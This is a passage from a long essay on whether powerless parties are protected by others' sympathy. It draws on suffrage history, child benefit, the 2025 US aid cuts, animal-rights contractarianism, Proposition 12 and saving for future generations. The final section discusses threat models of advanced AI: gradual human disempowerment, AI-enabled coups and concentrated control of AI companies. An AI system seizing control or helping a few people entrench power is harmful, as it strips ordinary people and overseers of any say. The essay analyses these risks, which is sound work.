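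Miller's figures fit several explanations, only some of which involve a difference in sympathy. Fathers may have known less than mothers about what was killing their children, since mothers did most of the nursing. Women may have cared more about other people's children, or politicians may have feared the organisations that had just won the campaign for the vote. The figures therefore don't show that fathers cared less than mothers about whether their own children lived.

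The children still had no power of their own. They depended on adults who cared about them, and although more of those adults could now vote, the children's protection could still shrink. Morgan-Collins (2018) lists several other studies in which public spending rose after women's suffrage, especially on maternity and education, but notes that some of the early success was later reversed. For example, Congress began to fund health care for mothers and infants in 1921 but let the funding lapse in 1929.

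### Paying the mother instead of the father

A change in British family policy let economists test a similar claim inside the household. If a husband and wife want the same things, it should not matter which of them receives the money. In the late 1970s the government phased out a tax allowance for children, which had mostly raised fathers' take-home pay. It was replaced by child benefit, a cash payment that normally went to mothers. By 1980 a family with two children received about £500 a year, or around 8 per cent of a typical man's earnings.

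In *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?* (1997), Shelly Lundberg, Robert Pollak and Terence Wales compared national survey data on household spending from before and after the change. They looked mainly at clothing because surveys record spending on men's, women's and children's clothes separately, whereas grocery bills don't show who ate the food. After the change, families with children spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's.

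Julie Hotchkiss objected in 2005 that spending had also shifted from men's clothes to women's among couples without children, who received no child benefit. Fashion or women's growing earnings might therefore explain part of the result. In 2008 Jennifer Ward-Batts used records of individual households instead of group averages and again found that the change in payments had affected what families bought. So there is reasonable evidence that who received the money mattered, though the effect on women's clothing is less certain than it first appeared.

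Even the original result would not prove that fathers neglected their children. More spending on children's clothes need not leave the children better off overall, and a mother may buy the clothes because she does the shopping. In *Who Benefits from Child Benefit?* (2012), Laura Blow, Ian Walker and Yu Zhu found that when child benefit rose unexpectedly, parents spent a surprising amount of the extra money on alcohol. The economists took this as a sign that parents had been protecting their children from changes in the family's income all along, so that a windfall went mostly to the adults.

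Parents' sympathy for their children is probably the strongest sympathy that any powerless group can rely on. If it still matters to children which parent controls the money, it must matter far more to people who depend on strangers which strangers control it.

### The American aid cuts

At the start of 2025, millions of people in poor countries relied on American money for HIV drugs, malaria treatment or food. Very few of them had any say in American politics. On 20 January, President Donald Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. Four days later the State Department told organisations to stop work on almost all existing programmes. It soon made an exception for life-saving help, but many organisations could not get paid or had already sent their staff home.

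On 10 March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the government was cancelling about 5,200 contracts, which made up 83 per cent of the programmes at USAID, the agency that ran most American aid. On 1 July USAID stopped running aid programmes, and the State Department took over those that remained.

Congress had already voted for the money, but this did little to slow the president. In July 2025 Congress itself agreed to cancel about $8 billion in foreign aid, though it spared the main HIV programme after some Republican senators objected. Aid organisations sued over other withheld funds, in a case to which the patients were not parties. In September the Supreme Court let the government withhold $4 billion for the time being, partly because the organisations probably had no right to sue under the law that governs withheld money.

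Rubio said that all foreign spending must make America safer, stronger or more prosperous. By this standard, benefits to recipients count only through their effects on Americans, which is close to how a contractarian would treat a powerless party whom no bargainer cared about. Rubio said that many of the cancelled contracts had not served the national interest and that some had harmed it, and he denied that the cuts had killed anyone. The administration also argued that other rich countries should pay more, that too much of the money went on overheads, and that aid had made governments dependent.

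Researchers who estimated the deaths used models and reached very large figures. Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet*, projected about 14 million additional deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 million to 19.7 million). About 4.5 million of these would be children under five. They estimated how death rates in 133 countries had varied with USAID funding between 2001 and 2021, then assumed that cuts of 83 per cent would last and that nobody else would fill the gap. If other donors or governments stepped in, or if well-funded countries had improved for other reasons, the true number would be lower.

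In *How Many Lives Does US Foreign Aid Save?* (2025), Charles Kenny and Justin Sandefur of the Center for Global Development estimated that US aid saves about 3.3 million lives a year, with a range of 2.3 million to 5.6 million. They divided US spending on each kind of aid by the estimated cost of saving a life that way. That many lives would be lost each year if all the aid stopped, but much of the most effective aid continued. By November 2025, a running estimate by Brooke Nichols, who models diseases at Boston University, had reached about 600,000 deaths from the cuts, roughly two thirds of them children. The uncertainty is wide, but the toll would be very high even if Nichols's estimate were off by several hundred thousand.

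The cuts could happen without Americans ceasing to care about the distant poor, because a small number of officials cared less or doubted that the aid worked, and voters seldom cared enough about aid to change their votes over it. A president who tried to stop old-age pensions in the same way would have faced tens of millions of angry pensioners at the next election.

Some of the sympathy later had an effect. Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health for 2026, more than twice what the administration had requested. Meanwhile, the administration began replacing many of the old programmes with agreements between governments. In the first, signed in December 2025, the United States offered Kenya up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its own health spending by $850 million.

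### Gaining a voice

Kenya's government can refuse an agreement, look for other partners and raise taxes of its own, so it has some bargaining power, though not much. How much this helps a Kenyan with HIV depends on whether she can hold her government to account. If she can, she has some of the power that American women gained over their legislators, and she no longer relies entirely on foreigners' sympathy. But a poor country may still be unable to afford what foreigners used to pay for, and a patient whose drugs run out this month can't wait for tax revenue to grow.

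Because women, workers and colonised peoples gained power of their own, historians can compare how they fared under other people's protection and after it. Miller's figures suggest that the difference can be large. Many American men in 1910 loved their wives and children, but children were dying whom a modest amount of public spending would have saved.

Power brought women less than equality, as Thompson had predicted. He wanted women to have the same rights as men, but he expected them to remain poorer in a competitive economy because they bore the children and were on average physically weaker. He hoped that people would instead form large co-operative communities that supplied everyone's needs and insured every member against misfortune. John Stuart Mill warned that people's interests are secure only when the people themselves are both able and "habitually disposed to stand up for them",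 so a vote that politicians expect nobody to use gives little protection.

Sympathy also helped women win the vote, which gave them bargaining power of their own. Women could not vote themselves into the electorate, so legislatures made up almost entirely of men had to admit them, and did. John Stuart Mill thought that every peaceful extension of the vote depended on the growing influence of those without it over those who had it. Women had petitioned, marched, written books and argued with their husbands for decades before they won.

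## Animals and future people: where sympathy runs short

Unlike women and workers, animals and future people cannot use other people's sympathy to gain power of their own. A hen will never vote, and people born in 2300 will vote only after we have decided what to leave them. Others have to care about them for as long as they need protection, and care enough to prevail over those who gain by harming them.

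### Which animals people care about

Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, sets out a deliberately crude contract to see what animals would get from it. People who can understand and accept the contract have rights under it, and they can also write in protection for those they love, such as young children. Enough people are fond of dogs, cats, whales, baby seals and bald eagles that the contract would protect them too. But few people care about farm animals or laboratory rats, so the duties concerning them grow weaker, "perhaps to vanishing point". On this theory, causing these animals pain is not wrong if no one else minds, even though their pain is just as real.

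The animals with the least protection are the ones people use most. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, the great majority of them chickens, according to the Food and Agriculture Organization. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics* says that people are outraged by "puppy mills", which breed dogs in bad conditions, but tend to dismiss the victims of factory farms, where conditions are as bad or worse, as just animals. Someone who eats chicken every week has a reason not to grow fond of chickens, so sympathy may be weakest for the animals that most need it.

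Regan thinks a theory with these results must be wrong because it would treat human beings the same way. The contract needs only enough signatories to enforce it, and they can leave out anyone else. He compares this to saying that apartheid would not have been wrong if few white South Africans had been upset by it.

A contractarian could answer that black South Africans were not powerless. They were most of the country's workers, and their strikes and boycotts made apartheid expensive, so they had a claim to better terms whatever white people felt. That answer may work for South Africa, though it makes the wrongness of apartheid depend on how much trouble its victims could cause. It does not extend to chickens, because they cannot organize to put pressure on people.

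Jan Narveson, a contractarian, accepts roughly the result that Regan finds intolerable. In his view, rights belong to those who stand to gain from an agreement and can make and keep one. Animals cannot keep agreements, and people can usually get what they want from them without offering anything. Narveson set out this position in *A case against animal rights* (1986), at a conference where he and Regan shared a platform. He holds that animals' suffering, which he does not deny, gives a self-interested person no reason to accept limits on how he treats them.

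Jamieson (1981), in *Rational Egoism and Animal Rights*, objected that Narveson's position permits the same indifference to human beings whose mental abilities are no greater than an animal's. Defenders of the usual treatment of animals often say that such people are safe because the rest of us feel for them. Norcross, in *Three Approaches to the Ethical Status of Animals*, calls human outrage "a very fragile thing" to rely on. Societies have often mistreated a group systematically without anyone else feeling much sympathy for it. If people now feel a sympathy for a severely disabled person that they do not feel for a dog, they could have felt differently.

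### Safe while enough people care

Brian Barry rejected mutual advantage and thought we owe others impartial concern, so he seemed likely to offer animals something better. In 1989 he examined a theory by the philosopher David Richards, who, like Rawls, asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Richards ruled out the possibility that the choosers might turn out to be animals, but he expected them to protect animals because they would know that people generally have some sympathy with animals.

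Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, objected that the choosers should not "know" something false. Sympathy for animals varies widely across times and places, and it goes mainly to pets and similar animals, seldom to those people regard as food, game or pests. Carruthers similarly doubts that attachment to pets is a fixed part of human nature. Barry added that most of the suffering people cause animals is a by-product of making money or publishing research, so a rule against cruelty for its own sake would prevent little of it.

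He concluded that if the choosers pursue their own ends, animals can be sure of protection only if they are among the parties whose consent is needed. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not represent a monkey or a dog, since Rawls was willing to have someone represent a day-old baby, which cannot negotiate either.

Barry did not follow this advice in his own theory, published in 1995. It is based on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the people judging those principles know who they are. Garner (2012) points out in *Much Ado About Nothing?* that they therefore know they are human. Animals enter the theory only because some of these people think a good society would treat animals well, just as others think it would preserve ancient buildings. A pig farmer can reasonably reject a principle that would ruin him for the sake of somebody else's idea of a good society.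 Garner thinks that applying the theory literally would leave farm animals worse off than they are now, because European governments have begun to forbid some of the worst practices over the industry's objections.

Barry thought that a fair democratic vote, rather than a veto, could settle some disputes about what is good, such as whether to build a dam that would wipe out a species of fish. Garner notes that even if such a vote protected animals, a later one could go against them. He also doubts that a liberal state would hold many of these votes, because liberals prefer to let people follow their own consciences where they can. Letting each person decide whether to buy meat respects people on both sides of the dispute but does not protect the animals.

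Some contractarians would appoint trustees to speak for animals. Garner accepts that a trustee could represent an animal's interests directly. But the appointment would depend on enough people wanting it, as would the secondary standing that Morris and Cohen describe.

Garner's main example of fragile protection was the British ban on hunting foxes with dogs, which Parliament passed in 2004 after decades of campaigning. Writing after Labour had lost power, he thought repeal was likely. He was right that nothing prevented it, but it did not happen. In 2015 the Conservative government put off a vote on relaxing the ban because it expected to lose, and the ban remained law in the following years. Hunting was a minority pastime that most voters disliked, so they gave up nothing by protecting foxes, whereas most voters would have to give something up to protect pigs.

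Garner does see some merit in the indirect view. It describes fairly accurately how animals get onto the political agenda, which is because people care about them. But he thinks animals would be permanently protected only if people recognised that justice forbids the harm done to them, whatever people want.

Even that might promise too much, since people can also stop recognising demands of justice. Black Americans in the South gained the vote as a constitutional right after the Civil War, then lost it for most of a century. But someone who believes a pig has a claim of its own still has a reason to protect it after the public has turned its sympathy to something else.

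### A mouse's life for ten euros

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested how much students in Bonn would give up for an animal they had never met. In one part of the experiment, each participant could take 10 euros and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live out its natural life of about two years. The experimenters carried out these choices. Laboratories had bred the mice but no longer needed them and would otherwise have killed them all, so the experiment saved the ones the students spared.

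About 46 per cent took the money. Other students bargained in pairs, with a seller who was responsible for a mouse and a buyer negotiating how to divide 20 euros. They received the money only if they agreed on a price and let the mouse die, so either of them could save it by refusing. In these pairs, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to let their mouse die for 10 euros or less. In a larger market, with nine sellers and seven buyers, 76 per cent were.

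Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values. They suggested that traders share the guilt, see others trading too, and are distracted by haggling from the mouse whose life is at stake. If they are right, bargaining to protect a powerless party would weaken the resolve of the people who care about it.

But the markets ran for ten rounds, while the students who decided alone did so only once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, repeated the comparison and got the same difference. They then added versions of the experiment that separated the effect of trading from the effect of facing the choice repeatedly, and found that repetition caused the decline. They concluded that neither their results nor those from Bonn support the claim that markets erode morals.

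The correction answers the charge against markets, but it does not help animals much, because shoppers face the same temptation every week. Someone who buys eggs fifty times a year has to choose the more expensive box fifty times. If they give up after a few months, they do little more for hens than someone who never cared.

The correction also doesn't affect the results for the students who chose alone. Nearly half of them would not give up 10 euros to save a mouse's life, but the rest did so for a mouse they would never see again, and keeping hens out of cages adds far less than 10 euros to the price of a box of eggs. The students, however, had been told exactly what would happen to the mouse and that it depended on them. A shopper knows much less, and can reasonably doubt that buying one box of eggs changes anything for any hen.

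### Proposition 12

When a law bans the sale of products from tightly confined animals, shoppers don't have to resist buying them every week. In November 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which set minimum space for laying hens, breeding pigs and calves raised for veal. Each breeding pig must have at least 24 square feet (about 2.2 square metres), enough to turn round in. The law also forbids shops in California to sell eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in less than the minimum space, wherever the farm is.

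At the time, fewer than one in five laying hens in the United States lived outside cages, so many people who voted for the measure must have been buying eggs from caged hens. They need not have been hypocrites, because one shopper who pays extra makes almost no difference to how farmers treat hens, while a voter who supports a binding rule agrees to pay on condition that millions of others pay too. In this respect the treatment of hens is a moral public good, like the relief of poverty, and votes are a better measure than purchases of how much people care about it.

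Most of the cost fell on people who had no vote in California. Californians eat about 13 per cent of the country's pork but raise hardly any pigs. Pork producers elsewhere argued that California was in effect regulating farms in Iowa and North Carolina, and that the Constitution did not allow it. In May 2023 the Supreme Court rejected their challenge by five votes to four. Three of the five thought that judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against the moral benefits that Californians saw in the law, and that voters should decide instead. After further delays in the state courts, California began fully enforcing the pork rules at the start of 2024.

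The losers turned to Congress, where a bill introduced in 2023 would have stopped states from setting conditions on how farmers in other states produce food. In 2024 the House Agriculture Committee put a narrower version, aimed at livestock rules, into its farm bill, but the full House never voted on the bill. Supporters introduced new bills in 2025, including the Save Our Bacon Act. That July the federal government also sued California, claiming that its hen rules had raised egg prices and conflicted with federal law. By the end of 2025 Congress had passed none of the bills, and Proposition 12 was still in force.

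The law survived in large part for reasons that had little to do with pigs. The justices who upheld it were protecting states' freedom to decide what their shops may sell. Some conservative members of Congress opposed the bills for the same reason. So did some pork producers who had already paid to convert their barns, since repeal would have let competitors who had spent nothing undercut them. Sympathy got the law passed, and then other people had their own reasons to defend it. A powerless party is safer with such allies than when it relies only on those who care about it, though these allies would stop protecting the pigs as soon as their own interests changed.

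The law's supporters also asked voters to give up fairly little. The pigs get more room, but farmers still send them to slaughter, and a measure to stop that would not have come close to winning 63 per cent.

A similar campaign in Europe won only a promise to propose a law, which the European Commission then put off. About 1.4 million people signed a petition to end the caging of farm animals, and in June 2021 the Commission said it would propose a ban by the end of 2023. Only the Commission can propose EU laws, so no ban could pass until it acted. By 2023 food prices had risen sharply, and the proposals it published that December covered the transport of animals and the breeding and sale of dogs and cats, but not cages. This illustrates Regan's point well, though the transport rules did cover farm animals.

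The petition's organisers took the Commission to court in 2024. The following year the Commission repeated its commitment and indicated that a proposal would come in late 2026. Each delay caused the Commission some embarrassment, but it affected the daily lives of the hundreds of millions of animals that European farmers keep in cages each year.

### Parents as representatives of the future

People know almost nothing about the individuals who will live in three hundred years, while they at least know what a hen looks like. Most philosophers who wanted a contract to protect these future people have relied on parents' affection for their children.

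In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their class, talents or tastes. They also do not know which generation they belong to, but they know that they all belong to the same one. This creates a problem about saving for later generations. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing they choose can change that, so if they care only about themselves, they will choose to save nothing.

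Rawls therefore assumed that the parties are like heads of families who want to promote the welfare of their nearest descendants. If everyone in the next generation has somebody in this one who cares about them, the parties will agree to save. Richards later borrowed this device for animals, which is why Barry says that Richards puts animals in exactly the position that Rawls gives to future generations.

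Jane English criticised the assumption in *Justice between Generations* (1977). If heads of families do the choosing, nobody in the theory can complain about injustice within the family, because one member speaks for all. Thompson had made much the same objection to James Mill. English also thought the assumption was unnecessary, because Rawls could require the parties to choose a principle they would want earlier generations to have followed as well. People who do not know when they live would then have a selfish reason to favour saving, since they would inherit what their predecessors saved.

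Rawls eventually adopted this solution, which he credited to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit as well as to English. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the parties must agree on a rate of saving that they would want all previous generations to have followed, so the protection of future people no longer depends on anyone's affection for them.

Barry thought that Rawls had made duties to future generations "parasitic on justice among contemporaries" (quoted in Garner). If we must save only because living parents want their children to be well off, then a generation that wastes everything wrongs those parents rather than the people who inherit the waste. Barry even preferred Rawls's view that cruelty to animals is wrong but not unjust, because it at least gives us a duty concerned with the animals themselves.

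A contractarian of Gauthier's kind cannot use the later version, because it depends on the parties not knowing what they have inherited. Real bargainers know whether their grandparents built roads and reservoirs, and no agreement made today can change what their grandparents did. Ann and Ben will leave something for people who live after them only if they want to.

### Half as much for each generation

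Suppose that Ann cares half as much about her child's well-being as about her own, and that her child will feel the same about the next generation, and so on. Part of the child's well-being consists in how the grandchild fares, so Ann's concern passes down the line and halves at every step. If *c*₀ is what Ann herself enjoys, *c*₁ what her child enjoys and so on, her overall well-being is

*c*₀ + ½*c*₁ + ¼*c*₂ + ⅛*c*₃ + …

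The weight on the tenth generation is ½ multiplied by itself ten times, or 1/1,024. So Ann would give up one sack of grain for a descendant in that generation only if it saved the descendant from losing more than about a thousand sacks.

Ann cares little about each distant descendant, but she may have a great many of them. If everyone has two children, there will be 1,024 in the tenth generation, ignoring marriages between distant cousins. Her concern for each is about a thousandth of her concern for herself, so she cares as much about all of them together as she does about herself. She should support a policy that takes one sack from everyone now living and saves everyone in the tenth generation two.

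Ann would still do almost nothing on her own. A person in the tenth generation has 1,024 ancestors in Ann's generation, and each cares about him as little as she does. If Ann alone could save him two sacks, she would give up at most a five-hundredth of a sack to do so. His ancestors' concern adds up to a lot only if they all contribute, as with Waldmann's taxpayers and the poor.

The calculation is very sensitive to how fast concern fades. If concern falls to a third with each generation, the whole tenth generation together gets less than a fiftieth of the concern that Ann has for herself. It also gives people without children no reason to care, and it works only if Ann would add up her faint feelings for a thousand strangers. People are not good at this, and one child trapped in a well can move a country more than a famine does.

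### When parents act too late

A more hopeful view of parental care is that people today may not need to care about the tenth generation, because the ninth will. In *Man's Responsibility for Nature* (1974), John Passmore described a chain of love in which each generation looks after the next. If every generation does so, everyone is protected, however far in the future they live.

This works well for anything each generation uses in turn. If Ann exhausts the soil, her children will go hungry, so she looks after it for their sake. They inherit good land and look after it for theirs. The soil is still fertile three hundred years later, though no one thought more than thirty years ahead.

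Suppose a drum of poison is buried on Ann's land. It will do no harm for two hundred years, but then it will leak, and her descendants in the eighth generation will lose 1,000 sacks in all. She could have it sealed for 10 sacks. She weights that generation's losses at 1/256, so she counts the leak as a loss of about 4 sacks and leaves the drum alone. Her children and grandchildren will be safe, so concern for them gives her no reason to act.

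If sealing the drum still takes 10 sacks in later generations, the chain protects the victims. They are two generations nearer to Ann's grandchildren than to Ann, so the grandchildren would count the leak as a loss of almost 16 sacks and would give up 10 to stop it. Even if they put it off, a later generation would be still more willing.

But damage often becomes more expensive to prevent as time passes. Suppose the drum corrodes and the price doubles with every generation. Each generation's concern for the victims also doubles, so it never catches up with the price. Ann would have to pay 10 sacks to avoid what she feels as a loss of 4, and the victims' parents would have to pay 1,280 to avoid what they feel as a loss of 500. The ratio is the same for every generation in between, so nobody acts, although 10 sacks at the start would have saved 1,000. The victims are also harmed if the drum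 can be sealed only before it is buried. The seventh generation may love its children as much as any parents ever have, but it can no longer protect them.

So a chain of parents protects distant people against harms that somebody close to them can still prevent without too much sacrifice, but not against harms that skip the generations in between and are easy to stop only at the beginning.

Some people care about the distant future for reasons other than fondness for their descendants. In 2008 the United States Environmental Protection Agency limited the radiation that people living near a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, could receive over the next million years. Nobody's fondness for their descendants reaches that far. The officials and the campaigners who pressed them must have thought it would be wrong to poison people, whenever they lived. Setting the limits required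 little sacrifice from people with bargaining power, but building the store meant that some of them would have to live near it. The store never opened, largely because Nevadans did not want it, and the waste stayed at power stations around the country.

### Voting for the next group

In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and their colleagues tested what people will leave for strangers who come after them. Five players recruited online shared a pool of 100 units, each worth a small sum of money, and each player could take up to 20. If together they took no more than 50, the pool refilled for a new group of five. If they took more, all later groups got nothing. To keep the pool going, players had to take an average of no more than 10 each, half of what they were allowed. The people who benefited would never meet them and could not repay them.

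When the players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool, usually within one or two groups, even though roughly two thirds of them took 10 or less. One greedy player was enough to destroy it. If four players take 10 each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, and the next group finds the pool empty.

In another version the five players voted on how much to take, and everyone got the median of the five proposals, the one in the middle. Now groups consistently kept the pool going. The rule would help even if it didn't change how anyone behaved. If each player has a two-in-three chance of showing restraint, all five will do so in only about 13 per cent of groups, but at least three, enough to keep the median low, will in 79 per cent. The voting groups did even better than this. Hauser and his colleagues explain that many people are willing to hold back if their restraint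 won't be wasted, and the vote reassured them that the others would have to hold back too.

The vote had to bind everybody to protect the pool reliably. In another version it bound only some of the players and let the others take what they liked, and the pool usually ran out. A country that votes to limit its own fishing is in a similar position if its neighbours don't limit theirs.

These results are better than the ultimatum games with a powerless third player would suggest, perhaps partly because nobody with a veto was competing for the money. Restraint also did more good in Hauser's game, where five people who together gave up 50 units left 100 for the next group, and might keep many later groups supplied as well. In Tilburg, a proposer who gave a little more to the powerless player helped one person by only the amount he gave up.

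The players were also deciding about people who would turn up soon and want money, as they did, whereas voters thinking about the year 2300 have to guess what will matter then. Most of the players also cared to some degree about those who came next. A median vote gives the middle person what he wants, so if three of five had preferred to empty the pool, the vote would have emptied it and overruled the two who wanted to leave something.

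Each new group also held its own vote. No majority could stop a later one from taking everything, and if one group failed to show restraint, the pool was gone for good. If 95 groups out of 100 would vote for restraint, the chance that every group does so is about 60 per cent for ten in a row and 21 per cent for thirty.

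## When a few people control advanced AI

Ben has been fairly safe so far because Ann needs his help at harvest. Suppose Ann buys a machine that brings in 100 sacks from her land without anyone's help. Ben can still grow 10 sacks on his own field, but he adds nothing to Ann's harvest, so self-interest gives her no reason to share it with him. He could threaten to raid her barn, but if the machine also guards the barn, the threat is worthless. If Ann then decides to take his field too, he can't stop her. Ben has become a powerless party like Cara, even though he is as strong and as willing to work as before.

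### When nobody needs your work

Advanced AI could put most people in Ben's new position. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that this could happen through "gradual disempowerment", without any AI system suddenly seizing control. As Jedlička (2026) explains in *Why do we need social singularity?*, they expect AI systems to replace workers and then the people who make economic decisions, to produce much of what people read and watch, and to run the state so efficiently that it no longer depends on citizens taking part. Institutions would slowly stop serving human interests, and people would be unable to reverse the change.

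A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, whatever its leaders feel about them. It also needs soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse to carry out its orders. If machines did all this work, a government could ignore its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. The powerful would have reason to protect citizens as a form of insurance only if they expected to lose their own position one day.

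Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that people would stop earning wages but doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its power. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn something, governments can tax it heavily. He also finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China or the heads of AI companies would lose control if AI systems had the aims their developers intended, because these leaders are few and truthful AI advisers could warn them in time. Davidson therefore thinks that power would probably end up with a few owners, executives and officials. He guesses that this is about ten times more likely than everyone losing power to AI systems that have the intended aims.

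On Davidson's account, Ben's position depends on what he owns. If he has a tenth of the shares in Ann's machine, he gets 10 sacks a year without working. But someone has to make Ann pay him, and the courts and police no longer need Ben either. Someone who lives only on dividends also can't earn back what he loses, as a worker can. Ann may still respect Ben's shares because she relies on the same courts to protect hers. That would protect Ben even if she had no sympathy for him, but it wouldn't protect people who owned no shares.

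Jedlička himself objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. People notice what is happening to them, argue about what it means, and organise. In the scenarios he criticises, each development reinforces the danger and none provokes a reaction strong enough to reverse it. Yet such conflict has often changed how societies used new technology. He thinks the greatest disruption might even come before the most advanced AI, because people will act in anticipation of it.

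Davidson is probably right that most people would not give up their position quietly. But their resistance will have the most effect while others still need them, because people whom nobody employs cannot put pressure on anyone by striking. He hopes that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, although they would also lose leverage each year.

### Fewer people with a say

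A power-holder is a person or group with a real say in how resources are used after advanced AI. *The value of moral diversity*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for such AI, describes several ways the world could end up with few power-holders. A small group in an AI company or a government might use AI to carry out a coup and then make its power permanent. Automation might move income from workers to owners, and ownership is far more unequal than earnings. One country might come to dominate the world, leaving its citizens or its rulers to decide for everyone else.

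The first of these would be a crime in most countries, but power over AI companies is already concentrated by legal means. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published its filing to sell shares to the public. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company's seven co-founders own a holding company with a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide. Public shareholders divide the other 49.9 per cent, however many shares they buy. A separate trust, which had four members and one empty seat, elects a majority of the board. If most of the founders agree, the seven founders and four trust members can together choose every director.

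The arrangement has limits. The founders' share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, and if most of them cannot agree, its votes follow those of the public. Controlling one company is also far from controlling the world, since Anthropic has competitors and governments can regulate it. But if such companies became as powerful as Davidson fears, much would depend on whom a few people happened to care about. The chairman of Anthropic's trust runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works to bring medical care to people in poor countries. Those people may be glad he is there, but they had no part in choosing him.

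The loss of ordinary people's power would also harm animals and future people, who depend on people who both care about them and have power. If the Californians who voted for Proposition 12 lost their political power, the state's pigs would lose their protectors, even if everyone there cared about pigs as much as before.

### One carer or two

The earlier harvest model gives an idea of how much a single carer's vote can matter. Cara got 6.25 of the 100 sacks when only Ann cared about her and Ann's concern followed a square root.

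If Ben cares about Cara exactly as Ann does, Cara gets 25 sacks, a quarter of the total, and Ann and Ben keep 37.5 each. When only Ann cared, the agreement gave Cara another sack only as long as Ann valued it at least as much as a sack of her own. With two carers, each needs to value it only half as much, because together they make up for the sack they give away. Under the square-root rule, the value of another sack halves when Cara has four times as many, so she gets four times as many sacks as when only Ann cared.

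If *n* bargainers all feel as Ann does, and *s* again stands for the strength of their feeling, Cara's share of the harvest is

*n*²*s*²/4,

until there is nothing left to give. With *s* at 0.5, as before, three carers would let her have about 56 sacks.

Suppose that Ben loses his say and Ann takes control of the whole harvest. Cara's share falls from 25 sacks back to 6.25, although Ann is just as kind as before and far richer. Ben now depends on Ann's sympathy too. If she cares about him as much as she does about Cara, his share falls from 37.5 sacks to 6.25.

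If Ben had never cared about Cara, she would get 6.25 sacks whether or not he had a say. But if Ben ruled alone, she would get nothing. Adding people to the bargain helps Cara only if some of them care about her.

### A million galaxies

Ann's concern for Cara faded as Cara got more, but some of the wishes that matter after advanced AI might not fade at all. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) discusses such wishes, using a large-scale version of the earlier argument about taxing the rich to help the poor. It traces the idea to Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1962 that the sight of poverty distressed him and that he benefited equally from its relief whoever paid. The term "moral public good" comes from Christiano's *Moral public goods* (2020), which made a similar case for taxing nobles to help peasants.

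Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill his galaxy with simulated copies of himself, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values a little, such as civilisations of happy people. He values a galaxy full of copies a thousand times as much as a galaxy devoted to the shared good, so *m*, the value of the shared good as a fraction of the private one, is 1/1,000.

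If each person acts alone, he fills his galaxy with copies of himself, which we can count as 1 unit of value to him. If they all agree to use their galaxies for the shared good, each gives up that 1 unit and gets a million galaxies worth 1/1,000 of a unit each, or 1,000 units in total. Each person is then a thousand times better off by his own standards, even if he is as selfish as before.

If *N* people took part in the agreement, each would gain *Nm* units and give up 1. The agreement is therefore worthwhile for them only if *Nm* is at least 1, which requires at least 1/*m* people, or a thousand in this example. If only 500 took part, each would give up a galaxy worth 1 unit to him for shared goods worth half a unit, and they would all do better to keep their copies.

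A lone ruler who owned all million galaxies and had exactly the same values would put nothing into the shared good. Using all the galaxies for copies of himself would be worth a million units to him, while using them for the shared good would be worth only a thousand. He would care about other people's happiness as much as everyone in the larger group did, and there would be as many galaxies as before, but the other 999,999 owners would not be there to match what he gave up.

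A second example adds ordinary comforts, which people want strongly at first and less as they get more of them. There is $100 trillion to spend, and people value copies of themselves five billion times as much as the shared good.

| Who controls the money | Spent on comforts | Spent on copies | Spent on the shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people, no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
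| 10 billion people with a binding agreement | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

Without an agreement, each of the 10 billion people spends $400 on comforts. Under an agreement, each person spends only $100, because every further dollar they give up moves $10 billion into the shared good. The threshold in this case is five billion people, so leaving out more than half of the 10 billion would reduce the shared good to nothing.

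The welfare of powerless parties could be a shared good of this kind. The model suggests that people who each care only a little about the powerless could together do a great deal for them, as long as enough of these people keep their power and can make one another contribute.

### Making everyone pay

Here too, each person would like the others to contribute while he does not. In the example with a million galaxies, someone who breaks the agreement keeps his copies, worth 1 unit, and still enjoys shared goods worth 999.999 units. He ends up with almost one unit more than if he had kept the agreement. If everyone reasons this way, nobody gets the 1,000 units of shared goods that the agreement would have produced.

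Forethought at first hoped that very capable AI would let people solve this with voluntary contracts, by making promises enforceable and negotiation easy. If a contract took effect only when everybody signed, nobody could enjoy the benefits without paying, but one person could block it by refusing to sign, even out of spite or confusion. If it required only 90 per cent to sign, each person could reasonably hope that the others would reach the target without him.

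Advanced technology might create a new way to avoid contributing to a shared good. If people could change their own desires, someone who foresaw the contract could stop caring about the good in advance. He would then have no reason to sign, so the contract's designer would leave him out, and the others would contribute to something he used to want. Everyone else would be tempted to do the same. The designer could announce beforehand that the contract would include anyone who had ever cared about the good, but then each side would race to commit first.

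Forethought concludes that it is probably best to spread power widely but keep a government that can tax people to pay for goods they vote for. Millions of independent states with no common authority would lose most of the advantage of having many power-holders. A million people who each care a little and cannot bind one another may be no better for Cara than one such person.

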